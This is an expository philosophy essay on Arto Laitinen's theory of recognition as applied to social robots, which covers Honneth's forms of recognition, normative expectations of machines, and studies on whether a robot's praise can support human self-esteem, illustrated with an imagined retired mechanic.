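# Arto Laitinen on robots and the human need for recognition

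## What is recognition, and why would anyone apply it to robots?

Arto Laitinen is a professor of philosophy at Tampere University in Finland. He works on recognition, the idea from Hegel and, more recently, Axel Honneth that people need others to see them as beings with needs, rights and merits before they can relate to themselves in a healthy way. Tampere University's *Philosophy* page also lists personhood and the ethics of technology among his interests. In *Robots and Human Sociality*, Laitinen (2016) asked what happens to this need for recognition when people deal with social robots, machines built to talk and interact with them. IOS Press published the ten-page paper in *What Social Robots Can and Should Do*, the proceedings of the Robophilosophy 2016 conference. In the same volume, Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2016) applied the theory to elderly care in *Social robotics, elderly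 care, and human dignity*. The abstract of *Robots and Human Sociality* is public, but the full text is not openly available from the publisher or in a self-archived copy.

Suppose a retired mechanic has a small robot at home that leads her through exercises for a bad shoulder. When she finishes a set, the robot says "well done", and she feels better. It isn't obvious why she should. On any ordinary view, the robot has no opinion of her. If she thinks it does, she is mistaken, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see what the words give her that a green light wouldn't. Still, people care about kind words in a way they don't care about green lights, and theories of recognition are an attempt to explain why.

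Engineers would say that a camera at a depot gate recognises a mechanic when it picks out her face. Ikäheimo and Laitinen (2011), in *Recognition and Social Ontology*, call this identification, and it can apply to anything: a bus can be identified as a particular bus, as one with a cracked window, or as a bus rather than a tram. They use "acknowledgement" for what people do with values, reasons and rules, as when a manager acknowledges that long service counts for something. Recognition in the sense used by philosophers who follow Hegel applies to persons, and perhaps to groups of them, and involves a favourable stance. The camera could therefore identify the mechanic correctly every morning for ten years while nobody at the depot recognised her in this sense. Likewise, a mistake about someone's identity need not be a failure to recognise them. Waelen (2022), in *The struggle for recognition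 in the age of facial recognition technology*, points out that a misspelled name in a passport is an error about identity that does not affect the holder's needs, rights or achievements.

### Love, rights and esteem

For Hegel, as Ikäheimo and Laitinen explain, recognition is part of what makes human persons and their institutions in the first place. Honneth, a German philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition of critical social theory, gives this idea a more psychological form, drawing on the American pragmatist George Herbert Mead. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, Honneth (1995) argues that someone can develop a practical relation to herself, a working sense of what she is worth and what she may ask for, only by learning to see herself from the standpoint of the people she deals with. Ikäheimo (2022) describes how this happens in *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*. A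 child takes in the evaluations contained in other people's treatment of her, and an adult still needs such treatment to maintain the resulting sense of herself. The mechanic formed hers long ago, but retirement threatens the treatment she needs to maintain it.

Honneth divides recognition into three forms, each tied to a different self-relation. The first, love, is strong attachment among a small number of people, including friends, parents and children, and romantic partners. In love, people respond to each other as creatures with needs, which supports self-confidence, the basic trust that one's needs are worth voicing. The mechanic's husband notices that she now dreads Monday mornings, so he arranges to be home. If he and the children treated her low mood as a nuisance, she would probably learn to keep quiet about it. Torture and rape are much worse failures of the same form of recognition.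 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* entry describes how they undermine a victim's trust in herself and in the world.

Honneth wants his scheme to be checkable against research, and some research supports the part about love. René Spitz observed infants who had everything they physically needed but had lost maternal care, and found severe disturbances in their behaviour. This is decent evidence that care provides something food does not, but it concerns infants and doesn't extend to a retired woman's standing among her former colleagues.

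The second form of recognition is rights, and the attitude that goes with them is respect. Respect responds to a person as someone who can decide for herself and answer for what she does, so it does not depend on merit. The worst mechanic at the depot has as much claim to it as the best. Respect supports self-respect. Honneth draws here on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote that having rights lets people look others in the eye as equals. The mechanic is entitled to her pension, so she need not be grateful for it, and she decides whether to have surgery on her shoulder. If the clinic's staff discuss the operation with her daughter instead of with her, they withhold respect, even if every word is kind. According to the Stanford entry, for most of history others routinely treated women and people of colour this way, like children unfit to help shape common rules.

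Unlike respect, social esteem is selective. People receive it for particular abilities, achievements and contributions, and it supports self-esteem, a person's sense that what she can do has value. For example, a foreman at a mechanic's farewell party might describe how she kept forty buses running through a winter when no spare parts came. In *Misrecognition, Misrecognition, and Fallibility*, Laitinen (2012) distinguishes several grades of esteem, including a basic esteem due to anyone whose job contributes to the common good and esteem in proportion to what a person actually did in the job. A card thanking "all our valued staff" expresses only the basic esteem, while the foreman's story recognizes the mechanic's own work.

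Retirement reduces esteem more than the other forms of recognition because, in Honneth's view, people in modern societies gain esteem mainly through work. According to the Stanford entry, some recognition theorists call mass unemployment a social pathology because it cuts a large part of the population off from esteem. The remedy would be to count activities outside the labour market as achievements too. Retirement has a similar effect on one person at a time.

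Putting so much weight on achievement is open to objections. People may prize things in themselves that contribute nothing to the common good (the mechanic may be proudest of her jokes). Standards of achievement also differ, and someone can expect esteem only from those who share hers. The Stanford entry adds, in a discussion of cultural groups, that esteem without accurate knowledge is arguably no esteem at all and amounts to a further insult. This worry also applies to the exercise robot, since "well done" is worth very little from a machine that would have said the same after a bad set. Ikäheimo reports a broader complaint that Honneth presents individual self-realization as an ideal implicit in every society when it may be peculiar to modern Europe. Honneth has wavered on the point. The complaint bears much more on how universal the need is than on whether a retired Finnish mechanic has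 it.

In the 2012 paper, Laitinen explains misrecognition as inadequate responsiveness to someone's normatively relevant features, the things about her that give others reason to treat her one way and not another. He argues that this is common to all the failures. The foreman, for example, might not have noticed what she did that winter, might have noticed but not seen that it called for thanks, or might have seen that and not cared. Laitinen also singles out the foreman who values good repairs but can't believe a woman made them. He suspects that this sort of systematic bias often hurts more than plain ignorance because it is more personal and more arbitrary.

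On this view, adequate recognition need not be pleasant or beneficial. In *On the Ambivalence of Recognition*, Laitinen (2021) accepts that honest and fitting criticism can lower someone's self-esteem, and that a person with an unlucky psychological make-up might receive all the recognition she deserves and still be miserable. He follows the political philosopher Michael Walzer in holding that a state can distribute only the social bases of self-respect, and that whether these lead to self-respect depends on the individual. The subtitle of the 2016 paper likewise refers to the social bases of self-esteem. So the foreman, like the robot, cannot give the mechanic self-esteem itself, though he can give her a basis for it. It also follows that her better mood after the exercises doesn't show that anything recognized her.

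### Mutuality and adequate regard

Whether a robot can be part of a recognition relation depends on who can give recognition and who can receive it. Laitinen (2010), in *On the Scope of 'Recognition'*, finds two plausible convictions in the literature that lead to different answers.

One is what he calls the mutuality insight. In Hegel's story of the master and the bondsman, the classic illustration, the master forces another man to submit, then finds the submission worthless because he has reduced the only person who could recognize him to someone whose judgement he doesn't accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* entry gives the similar example of a king who threatens to punish any subject who fails to honour him, and so finds the honour worthless. Likewise, if the mechanic thinks the foreman is a fool, his speech doesn't give her recognition.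 Laitinen says a person must recognize the other as a recognizer before the other's views can count as recognizing her. Even one-way recognition therefore requires something of both people. The one who recognizes must be able to hold such attitudes and must take the other as a person. The recipient must also be a recognizer and must accept the giver as one. Waelen, restating the account, adds that the recipient must be aware of what the giver is doing.

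According to the adequate regard insight, people want others to treat them properly in light of everything about them that matters, including their pain and their skill with a gearbox, and not merely to count them as recognizers. If so, recognition is at heart a fitting response to a relevant feature, and the response can be fitting even if no one notices or returns it. Suppose a colleague once defended the mechanic in a meeting she never heard about. On the adequate regard account he recognized her when he defended her, although on the mutuality account nothing between them yet counts as recognition. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, quotes Laitinen's one restriction, that recognition "must be responsiveness to normatively relevant features", and reports that he allows the recipients to include animals, states, the natural world and works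 of art. The recipient therefore needs only a feature that calls for a response, while much more is required of the recognizer, which has to do the responding.

Later writers tend to present these as two rival models. Laitinen wants to keep both, so he distinguishes recognizing and being recognized from successfully giving and getting recognition. The natural reading is that the colleague in the meeting recognized the mechanic, but that she got his recognition only if she later heard of it and thought his opinion worth having. Laitinen sides with adequate regard on the scope of the concept. He argues that responses to persons as persons are an important subclass of recognition, and that defining recognition to exclude everything else would settle too much in advance.

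### The robot in either role

On the mutuality account, the exercise robot recognizes the mechanic only if it takes her as a person with merits and she takes it as a judge whose view counts. She would quite possibly accept it as a judge, especially if she is lonely. But if the robot holds no attitudes, it can't take her as a person with merits, and she is wrong to believe that it has recognized her.

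The adequate regard account doesn't require her to think anything about the robot. It requires the robot to respond to her features, so much depends on what counts as a response. A robot with a motion sensor that says "well done" after a clean set and corrects her after a sloppy one at least tracks what she did. In that respect, it does better than the flattering machine or a foreman who praises everyone alike. Laitinen's notion of response is broad, ranging from immediate feeling to giving someone's merits due weight in practical reasoning, but in 2012 he names only human persons and groups as recognizers. Waelen observes that the 2010 distinction leaves open what sort of entity people can receive recognition from, and she is right that widening the range of recipients does not by itself widen the range of givers. A sensor lets the robot track a merit, but that seems different from caring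 about it.

The two accounts also differ on whether the mechanic can recognize the robot. On the mutuality account, only recognizers can be recognized, so a robot that isn't one can't be, however fond of it she becomes. On the adequate regard account, she can recognize it if it has some feature that merits a response. After thirty-five years with engines, she may well see that it is a well-made machine and so deserves some appreciation and a bit of care. She would not owe it respect as an equal. Because this account requires responses to fit their object, treating the robot as a person would be excessive and so would also fail as adequate regard.

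By 2016 Laitinen had set out three theses on some of these questions in an abstract. The first is that people's normative expectations of one another, about how others ought to behave and treat them, need not rest on anyone's commitments. The second is that people need to take the intentional stance toward robots, but that regarding a robot as a person would be a category mistake. The intentional stance is Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Laitinen places social robots in a new category between persons and mere things, with genuine normative expectations of its own. The third thesis is about self-esteem and returns to the two words the mechanic heard. According to Laitinen, feedback from a robot combines objective, non-social information with a kind of simulated recognition, and a robot can send a real recognitive message, one whose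 content expresses recognition, without being a recognizer itself.

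## Can we expect things of a robot without treating it as a person?

Suppose the exercise robot stops counting halfway through a set. The mechanic may have predicted that it would carry on, in which case she will predict differently tomorrow. Or she may think it ought to have carried on, which gives her grounds for complaint, and she needn't expect any less of it tomorrow. The second attitude is a normative expectation. Laitinen starts from the idea that people have normative expectations about how others behave and about how others regard and treat them. His first two theses concern whether anyone can sensibly have such expectations of a machine.

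### Norms without commitments

One influential view of recognition makes it look doubtful that we can expect things of a robot without treating it as a person. *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (Brinck and Balkenius, 2018) summarises the view of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom to recognise someone is to take her as a subject of commitments and entitlements, able to undertake responsibilities and exercise authority. If a physiotherapist says she will come on Tuesday, she commits herself to coming, and the mechanic is then entitled to wait in for her. If all social norms work like this, having a normative expectation of someone means holding her to what she has undertaken.

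Carassa and Colombetti (2015) describe what such a relation involves. If the physiotherapist is responsible to the mechanic for coming and doesn't come, the mechanic has standing to complain, and the physiotherapist owes her a reasonable excuse. A robot doesn't fit this description well. It could produce a sentence blaming a flat battery, and that information might be useful, but it is hard to see how the robot would be answering to her for anything.

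A defender of the commitment view might settle for something less than full commitment. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, hold that a sense of commitment generates or stabilizes people's expectations about what others will contribute to a goal, and look for ways to build robots that show this sense or prompt it in people. In a chapter of Hakli and Seibt's *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), they allow that full commitments between people and robots may be impossible. They suggest designing robots that lead people to act as if commitments were in force, because people would then find the robot more predictable and engage with it more. On this approach, the mechanic's complaint would be useful even though it would rest on a commitment that nobody had made.

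Ordinary cases support Laitinen's first thesis, that normative expectations do not require commitments. The mechanic expects strangers on a bus not to barge into her bad shoulder, though none of them has undertaken a commitment not to. A defender of Brandom could reply that boarding a bus commits a passenger to decent behaviour whether or not he acknowledges it. But then the commitment explains very little, since the only reason to think he has one is that everybody already expects the behaviour. Ingar Brinck, a philosopher at Lund University, similarly describes social norms as patterns of coordinated behaviour that emerge spontaneously and organize how people act towards each other, in an abstract for the International Social Ontology Society's *12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020).

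If normative expectations don't require commitments, they need only a standard that the thing in question can meet or fail to meet. This removes one obstacle for robots, although it doesn't show that robots understand norms. Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken, in another chapter that Hakli and Seibt summarise, separate three levels of social behaviour. At the first, chimpanzees conform to regularities that dominant members of the group enforce. At the second, three-year-olds follow a rule because others expect it of them, and protest when somebody breaks it. At the third, an agent follows a rule because the rule itself covers every case of the kind. Brandl and Esken think robots are unlikely to reach the third level, and so would not call them social agents. Laitinen can accept all this because his thesis concerns what people may expect of a robot, and a robot can fail to meet a standard it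 doesn't understand.

### The intentional stance and the personifying stance

The second thesis is about how far people should go in treating robots as they treat each other. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the design stance, in which people predict a thing's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. From the design stance, the mechanic expects a beep at the end of a set because the robot has a timer. From the intentional stance, she reasons that it "thinks" she is still sitting and "wants" her on her feet, so it will repeat the instruction. This works only if she also assumes that the robot acts rationally on its supposed beliefs and goals. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) criticises experiments on the intentional stance for neglecting this assumption. Participants mostly look at pictures of robots and choose between mentalistic and non-mentalistic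 descriptions, which reveals little about how people come to expect one action rather than another.

The mechanic needs the intentional stance because she doesn't know the software and has to somehow predict what the machine will do. The personifying stance goes much further, because it means regarding the robot as a person, with the standing that persons have. If it were one, she would need a serious reason to switch it off, and she might owe it an apology for shouting at it. Laitinen calls fully taking this stance a category mistake. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example was a visitor who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

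"Category mistake" suggests that no improvement in robots could make a difference. *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, a later paper by Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), leaves more room by observing that whether robots are or will be persons depends on what makes something a person. If personhood is a set of capacities such as sentience, self-consciousness and responsiveness to reasons, some future robot might qualify, and personifying a robot is closer to an ordinary error about what a particular machine can do. If personhood depends on the human form of life, no robot will ever qualify, and personifying one is a permanent category mistake.

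Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, gives a different reason for separating the two stances. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal had described a sociable robot as one that people interact with as if it were a person. Seibt objects that calling someone a person means taking on commitments towards her, not describing her. People either take on a commitment or they don't, and someone who only pretends to promise has made no promise. A robot's movements can resemble a greeting, so people can respond as if it were greeting them, but they can't partly take on the commitments owed to a person. This supports Laitinen's boundary, but on Seibt's view a person who personifies a robot does make commitments, even if the robot can't.

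It is less certain whether people can stay on the right side of the boundary. Strasser (2023) argues that people who take the intentional stance too easily adopt demanding assumptions about agency, and so risk ascribing full moral agency to machines without noticing. Strasser thinks the design stance also misleads, because some interactions with machines are more than tool use, and therefore proposes a new stance. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, think Dennett's two stances are enough to explain why people regard robots as artefacts yet interact with them as agents. Strasser's worry is a good reason to design robots carefully, but it doesn't show that someone who predicts a robot's behaviour by attributing goals to it must end up thinking she owes it respect.

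### Between persons and things

Laitinen rejects the choice between full persons and mere things as too coarse. People expect a guide dog to stop at the kerb, for example, without thinking it a person. But a dog can suffer and a robot perhaps can't, so robots need a separate argument. Seibt points out that a person who greets a car is playing make-believe, because the car does nothing in return, while a small humanoid robot such as NAO can return the greeting. Seibt also reports that children describe robots in mixed terms, such as "mechanical yet with feelings", and that adults show signs of confusion.

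Stakeholders interviewed for *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025), a study of customer-service robots in Dubai, also placed robots in a category apart from other machines. But their expectations were mostly about how a robot should look, which is different from expecting it to treat people properly. Such evidence shows that people find the old categories awkward, but it can't establish that a third one is correct. Laitinen himself calls the new category only vaguely demarcated.

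Laitinen argues that rewarding experiences caused by a robot's responses need not be deceptive, although regarding the robot fully as a person would be. His argument depends on there being a category between persons and mere things, because without one, anyone who warms to a robot seems to have mistaken a thing for a person. Suppose the mechanic enjoys the way the robot waits for her and slows down when her shoulder stiffens. The robot really does these things, so she can enjoy them without a false belief, but she is deceived if she enjoys them because she thinks it is fond of her.

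Seibt and her colleagues offer a psychological account that would fit this argument. In *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing*, they argue that people who interact with robots as social agents often perceive actual, non-human social capacities rather than projecting imaginary human ones. How often this happens is an empirical question, but Laitinen's "need not" could be true even if it is rare.

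Deception is a bigger concern in the 2019 paper than in the 2016 abstract. Laitinen and colleagues discuss Alice, a girl-like robot that asks an older person to do small things such as open a window. The request may get the person moving and make them feel useful, but Laitinen and colleagues ask in what sense the person has really helped. People also grow attached to what they look after, and it can count as deception if a user believes a one-way attachment is partly mutual. Laitinen and colleagues think this matters more for children and people with dementia than for healthy adults who understand the interaction. Caregivers in nursing homes did not mind whether residents with dementia took Paro, a robotic seal, for a robot, a seal or a baby. For children, Laitinen and colleagues suggest age limits like those on digital games. The defence therefore works best for someone like the mechanic,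 who knows what she is dealing with.

### What a robot ought to be

The 2016 abstract refers to "genuine normative expectations" towards robots without explaining what makes them genuine. The 2019 paper suggests an answer by distinguishing duties, which are norms about what to do and apply only to moral agents, from ought-to-be norms, which are about how a thing should be or function and apply to any artefact. Laitinen and colleagues cite the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars on ought-to-be norms and give two examples: clocks ought to show the time reliably, and chairs ought not to collapse under a person's weight. A slow clock has not neglected a duty, but the norm for clocks gives people duties. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, sellers ought to warn customers about unreliable ones, and someone whose clock runs slow ought to mention it when arranging to meet a friend.

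The norms for care robots come from the dignity of the people in their care. These robots ought to be such that they don't harm people and do help meet their needs. They ought to support people's ability to act for themselves, and support them as thinkers and subjects of experience. A robot that stood safely in a corner all day would harm no one but still fall short, because the norms also require help.

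Suppose that, some years later, a lifting robot in a care home tears the mechanic's bad shoulder while moving her from her bed to a chair. A falling tree could injure her too, but Laitinen and colleagues accept that it sounds odd to say the tree disrespected her dignity. There is no way that trees ought to be for our sake, whereas the robot literally ought to have been one that didn't injure her. In that sense, they say, a robot can violate the claims of human dignity, by causing harm that would breach a duty if a moral agent had caused it. If the robot is not a moral agent, it makes no sense to blame it.

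The blame, if there is any, belongs to people. The manufacturer may have tested the lift only on healthy shoulders, the seller may have called it suitable for everyone, or the home may have skipped its maintenance. Legislators may have required no testing, and Laitinen and colleagues extend the list to the voters who elected them. They don't say how to divide the responsibility, which they see as a practical challenge for social practices that have yet to develop. Everyone may also have taken reasonable care. The mechanic would still be right that the robot should not have done that, even though nobody did wrong. The manufacturer would now have a duty to fix the fault, and somebody probably ought to compensate her.

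This lets Laitinen have normative expectations of robots without attributing commitments or personhood to them, but it may give him too little. Ought-to-be norms also apply to clocks and chairs, so they don't put robots in a category of their own. Nor is it enough that the norms for care robots concern a person's agency and thinking, since a care home's staircase can block her agency too. A better answer is that a robot adjusts its behaviour to what she does, so it can treat her well or badly in many more ways. Even then, ought-to-be norms cover only half of what Laitinen says people expect of each other. They can require a robot to treat her in a certain way, but they can't sensibly require it to regard her in a certain way if it has no attitudes.

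Seibt describes the same middle ground by classifying interactions instead of robots. Laitinen read and commented on the first draft of the volume that contains her chapter. She divides an interaction between two parties into the processes that define it and asks how fully each party realizes each one. A party can realize a process in full or simulate it in one of five ways, from closest to loosest: replicating, imitating, mimicking, displaying and approximating. A greeting, for example, might consist of turning to face someone, saying hello and intending it as a greeting. The mechanic does all three in full. A robot might turn in full, imitate the hello and at best approximate the intention. If the processes vary independently, six possibilities for each of the three give 216 profiles for the robot alone.

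Seibt's scheme is much finer than a single category between persons and things, and it allows sociality to come in degrees. But its profile of a robot describes what the robot does, not what anyone may demand of it. The two approaches seem to complement each other. An ought-to-be norm could require a care robot to track a patient's pain closely but only to display concern, and Seibt's scheme would be used to describe whether it does. Part of her approach can also be used without the scheme. In *Carving Up Participation*, Zebrowski and McGraw (2022) adopt sociomorphing for their work on artificial general intelligence but drop the commitment to simulation.

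### Equality for the sake of a task

Brinck and her Lund colleague Christian Balkenius are more critical of emotional robots. They do not cite Laitinen, so theirs is an independent view, although an earlier paper of theirs directly precedes his in the 2016 proceedings. They object to childlike, cute robots that hold people's interest by mimicking emotion. Drawing on Honneth's three forms of recognition, they argue that such robots deceptively offer a relationship based on feeling, disrespect users by playing with their feelings and denying them equal standing, and degrade users by failing to recognize their value as persons. They blame the people behind the design, not the robots. They also warn that dependent users risk depression and physical illness, but cite no studies for this.

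The charge of deception applies only partly to Laitinen. He agrees that a user who takes the robot for a person is deceived, and under the 2019 account a designer who tries to produce that belief fails in a duty. But he denies that all the rewards depend on that belief. The charge about equal standing is weaker against him, since a robot that can't grant such standing can't really withhold it, and a user who knows this hasn't lost anything she was counting on. The charge of degradation doesn't depend on deception. If the mechanic's family left her with a cheerful robot for company and stopped visiting, she could understand what the robot was and still feel humiliated. Her complaint would be against her family, and showing that she isn't deceived wouldn't answer it.

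Brinck and Balkenius want robots to engage people without drawing on their emotions. They propose "functional equality", in which a person and a robot treat each other as equals for one task in one setting. First, each identifies the other and confirms it, for instance by returning a look. Holding the gaze amounts to agreeing to interact, and brief glances afterwards show that the agreement still stands. The two then take turns leading and following, and their movements fall into a shared rhythm, called entrainment. The requirements vary with the job. A robot that fetches things needs to coordinate its gaze with the user's, while one that accompanies a runner has to keep pace. A robot that says hello only because its script contains a greeting doesn't qualify, because the greeting doesn't start a joint activity.

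Brinck and Balkenius think this will change people's expectations of robots from empirical to normative. Someone who regards a robot as a tool watches it to predict what it will do, without helping it, while someone who regards it as a partner adjusts her own movements to make its next movement easier. Their view is close to Laitinen's first thesis, because the norms develop through face-to-face interaction and nobody has to give or demand reasons. In 2018 they thought that robots could already produce all the necessary behaviour, although they knew of no robot that fully met the requirements.

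Functional equality may not avoid the trouble they find in emotional robots. They describe being recognized as a strong, bodily experience that people can hardly ignore. If so, the mechanic may become attached to a robot that makes eye contact with her every morning, even if it never smiles. In one of the experiments they rely on, people gave more help to a robot that tried to match their mood, which is a point in favour of emotional design.

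A robot partner that adapts raises a further problem. *Robot Rulez!?*, a paper on robots in social practices, contrasts rigid practices with loose ones, whose participants can change how things are done. When the mechanic's grandchildren arrive, a physiotherapist may let her skip the last set, and after a few such visits the two have a new routine. A robot that holds her to the programme makes the practice too rigid. If it could instead help reshape the routine as the physiotherapist does, people might have to recognize it as a co-author of the practice, or even as a person. Ought-to-be norms don't settle this case, since they give people a standard for how a robot should function under norms that people have made.

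## Can a robot's praise support self-esteem?

A robot can treat a person exactly as it ought to and still have no opinion of her. Laitinen's third thesis is that she can nevertheless get objective information, "some kind of simulated recognition", and even real recognitive messages from it. This matters because he considers recognition from other people central to the social basis of self-esteem.

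As with the foreman's speech, she can get at most a basis for self-esteem, a reason she could give if she asked herself whether she was right to feel better. Flattery could raise her self-esteem without giving her a basis for it. An experiment might therefore show that robot praise raises people's self-esteem without showing that the praise gave them a basis for it.

### Three messages from one robot

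The abstract contains no example, so this one is only an illustration, and the way it sorts the robot's messages goes beyond Laitinen's text. Suppose the mechanic is learning to walk again after a hip operation, and a rehabilitation robot accompanies her along the corridor. At the end it reports that she walked 20 metres further than yesterday and says, "I'm proud of you." Then it passes on congratulations from the nurse, who has been following her figures from the ward office.

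When a robot tells an old woman in recovery how far she has walked, the distance doesn't express anyone's recognition of her, since she could have read it off a marked floor. It can still support her self-esteem by giving her a reason to stop doubting that her body will recover. But self-esteem in Honneth's sense includes the belief that one's abilities have value, and a measurement can't provide that. She may well hold that belief on her own. If she instead thinks an old woman's walking matters to nobody, a more accurate sensor won't help her.

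"I'm proud of you" is harder to classify. Its content expresses recognition, but the robot feels no pride. Somebody at the manufacturer probably wrote the line, or approved a system that generates such lines, for any patient who improves. It may then carry a thin form of recognition from people who believe that patients deserve credit for working at their recovery. Like a card addressed to "all our valued staff", it may be sincere without being about anyone in particular. Being proud of someone also usually presupposes a tie to her. The mechanic's daughter has such a tie, whereas a manufacturer in another country can at most approve. If the robot said "that was hard work, and it paid off", it would credit her with a merit without reporting a feeling that nobody has.

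The congratulations express the nurse's recognition, and the robot delivers them as a letter would. On the adequate regard account, the nurse recognized the mechanic when she saw the figures and gave her credit for them. On the mutuality account, the mechanic must also learn of this and think the nurse's opinion worth having. Both accounts require the nurse to have looked at the figures. If she ticked a box months ago telling the robot to congratulate everyone who improves, the message is much closer to the manufacturer's line, and if she knows nothing about it, the message is falsely presented as hers. The mechanic can't tell these cases apart by listening, because the robot delivers every message in the same voice.

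"Real recognitive message" could therefore mean two things. If a message is real whenever its content expresses recognition, the robot's "I'm proud of you" qualifies, but so would the same words from a parrot. The thesis is then true but not very interesting. If a real message has to convey recognition that somebody actually has for her, the nurse's congratulations qualify and the robot's "I'm proud of you" doesn't. The abstract doesn't make clear which meaning Laitinen intends. The second, stronger reading makes the better thesis, because it explains how a robot could contribute to the social basis of self-esteem without recognizing anyone, by passing on what other people think.

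The mechanic may still feel recognized when the robot says "I'm proud of you." Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language, much as people see faces in clouds. They think this tendency may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. If they are right, a patient could understand what the robot is and still take some pleasure in its praise.

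### Does it matter who gives the praise?

Marx, Könczöl and colleagues (2024), in *The Critical Robot*, came close to testing the effect of the information in feedback by itself. They gave 72 adults, mostly students, a memory task that involved spotting when a letter matched the one three places earlier. Either a human experimenter or Pepper, a humanoid robot, then told each participant that they had beaten 87 per cent of people or that 81 per cent had beaten them. The researchers assigned these results at random. After good news from the robot, people's self-esteem about their performance rose from 3.68 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. After good news from the human, it rose from 3.93 to 4.12, and the source made no significant difference. One would expect this if the information itself raised self-esteem, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

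However, the participants rated the robot much lower than the human for warmth, at 2.80 against 5.33 on a nine-point scale. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, also rose far more after good news from the human than from the robot, while bad news produced no such gap. Marx and colleagues suggest that good news from a person may also convey appreciation from somebody who matters socially. If so, the robot could only simulate that appreciation. But skin conductance is quite indirect evidence of feeling appreciated.

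An experiment with children used praise much more like "I'm proud of you". Pasupuleti, Mahzoon and colleagues (2025) had 23 children aged 10 and 11 at a school in Bangalore play a video game for half an hour a week over three weeks (*Gameplay With a Socially Supportive Virtual Robot Enhances Children's Global Self-Esteem*). For 12 of them, an animated robot appeared on the screen with the game. It used their names, followed the game with its eyes, clapped, and said things like "I see you worked hard today, and I'm proud of that." The other 11 heard the robot's voice give instructions but didn't see it. Overall self-esteem rose from 43.25 to 47.75 on a 60-point questionnaire among the children who saw the robot, and stayed at about 45.5 among the others.

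This is the best direct evidence that simulated recognition can raise self-esteem, but it isn't very strong. The children with the robot started with lower scores, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The design also can't separate the effect of the praise from the effects of the robot's face, gaze and company. Scores on a subscale for how popular and accepted the children felt rose equally in both groups, from 7.48 to 9.00 out of 12 on average. Pasupuleti and colleagues reasonably blame the subscale, but a simpler explanation is that a child can't learn what her classmates think of her from a robot saying it is proud of her.

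Friendly attention without a task seems to do less for self-esteem. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 people at a Singapore university to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a day over five days, and to keep a journal for another five. Participants rated the technology as more empathetic after the chats than after journaling (67.8 against 51.6 out of 100), but their self-esteem was slightly lower (2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale). This doesn't show that the chats did harm, because Ho and colleagues took no measurement before the experiment, and journaling may have raised self-esteem while the chats left it unchanged. Self-esteem was the only one of ten exploratory outcomes to show a difference, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were almost equally likely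 with or without a real effect.

Five studies of service robots in Chai, Li and Huang's *Machine talk* found that consumers prefer praise from humans but are more receptive to flattery from robots. Consumers took human flattery to be selfish and human praise to be generous, but saw no motive behind the robot's words. This fits the stronger reading of the thesis quite well. People value praise partly because somebody chose to give it, and a robot's lack of motives removes this value along with the suspicion of selfish flattery.

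The same trade-off may apply to support. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after support from an AI than from a human, and that this reduced fear improved their well-being. A patient ashamed of how slowly she walks could therefore benefit a great deal from a robot's support. But if she doesn't mind the robot watching because it has no opinion of her, she has the same reason to discount its praise.

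People's beliefs about the source can also outweigh the quality of the words. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Closeness isn't self-esteem, but the result suggests that better wording alone won't make a robot's praise worth as much as a person's. Some people may not discount a robot's praise enough, though, including those who most need a sound basis for self-esteem. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual paper, warns that people with low self-esteem tend to overvalue an AI's validation and may come to depend on it.

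None of these experiments gave people the same result with and without an AI's praise, or compared that praise with a real person's congratulations relayed by the AI. The evidence therefore supports the claim that information from a robot can raise self-esteem, and gives some support to the claim that simulated recognition can too. The thesis's most distinctive claim, that a robot can pass on recognition it doesn't have, remains untested.

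### Recognition in robotic care

In their 2016 paper on elderly care, Laitinen and colleagues test the common fear that a robot caretaker will deprive older people of human contact against the needs for respect, esteem and love. The 2019 paper also distinguishes types of care by where the human caregiver is. In robot-based care, the robot deals with the older person directly, as a home assistant might. In robot-assisted care, it supports a human caregiver, for example by lifting a patient or delivering supplies in the background. In teleoperated care, a caregiver controls the robot remotely.

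For each kind, Laitinen and colleagues ask how well it recognizes older people's vulnerability, their agency, and their subjectivity as people who think and feel, all of which their norms for care robots are meant to protect. The paper is conceptual, and they sum up its findings as "it depends", chiefly on the institutions and culture in which people use the robots.

It is much firmer about robot-based care on its own, which "cannot provide real recognition and communication". Laitinen and colleagues base this view on the difference between taking care of someone and caring about her. An advanced robot could take the mechanic's temperature, bathe her and bring her medicine. Caring about her requires empathy, the ability to imagine what it is like to be in her position, and they thought robots would lack this for the foreseeable future. They also compare robots with nurses, using Patricia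 Benner's list of nursing skills, which runs from meeting older people as individuals to being able to love and be loved. They thought programming all of these was extremely unlikely or even impossible. Skilled communication looks less remote now that language models can respond aptly on almost any subject, but apt responses can still be what Laitinen calls "simulated recognition".

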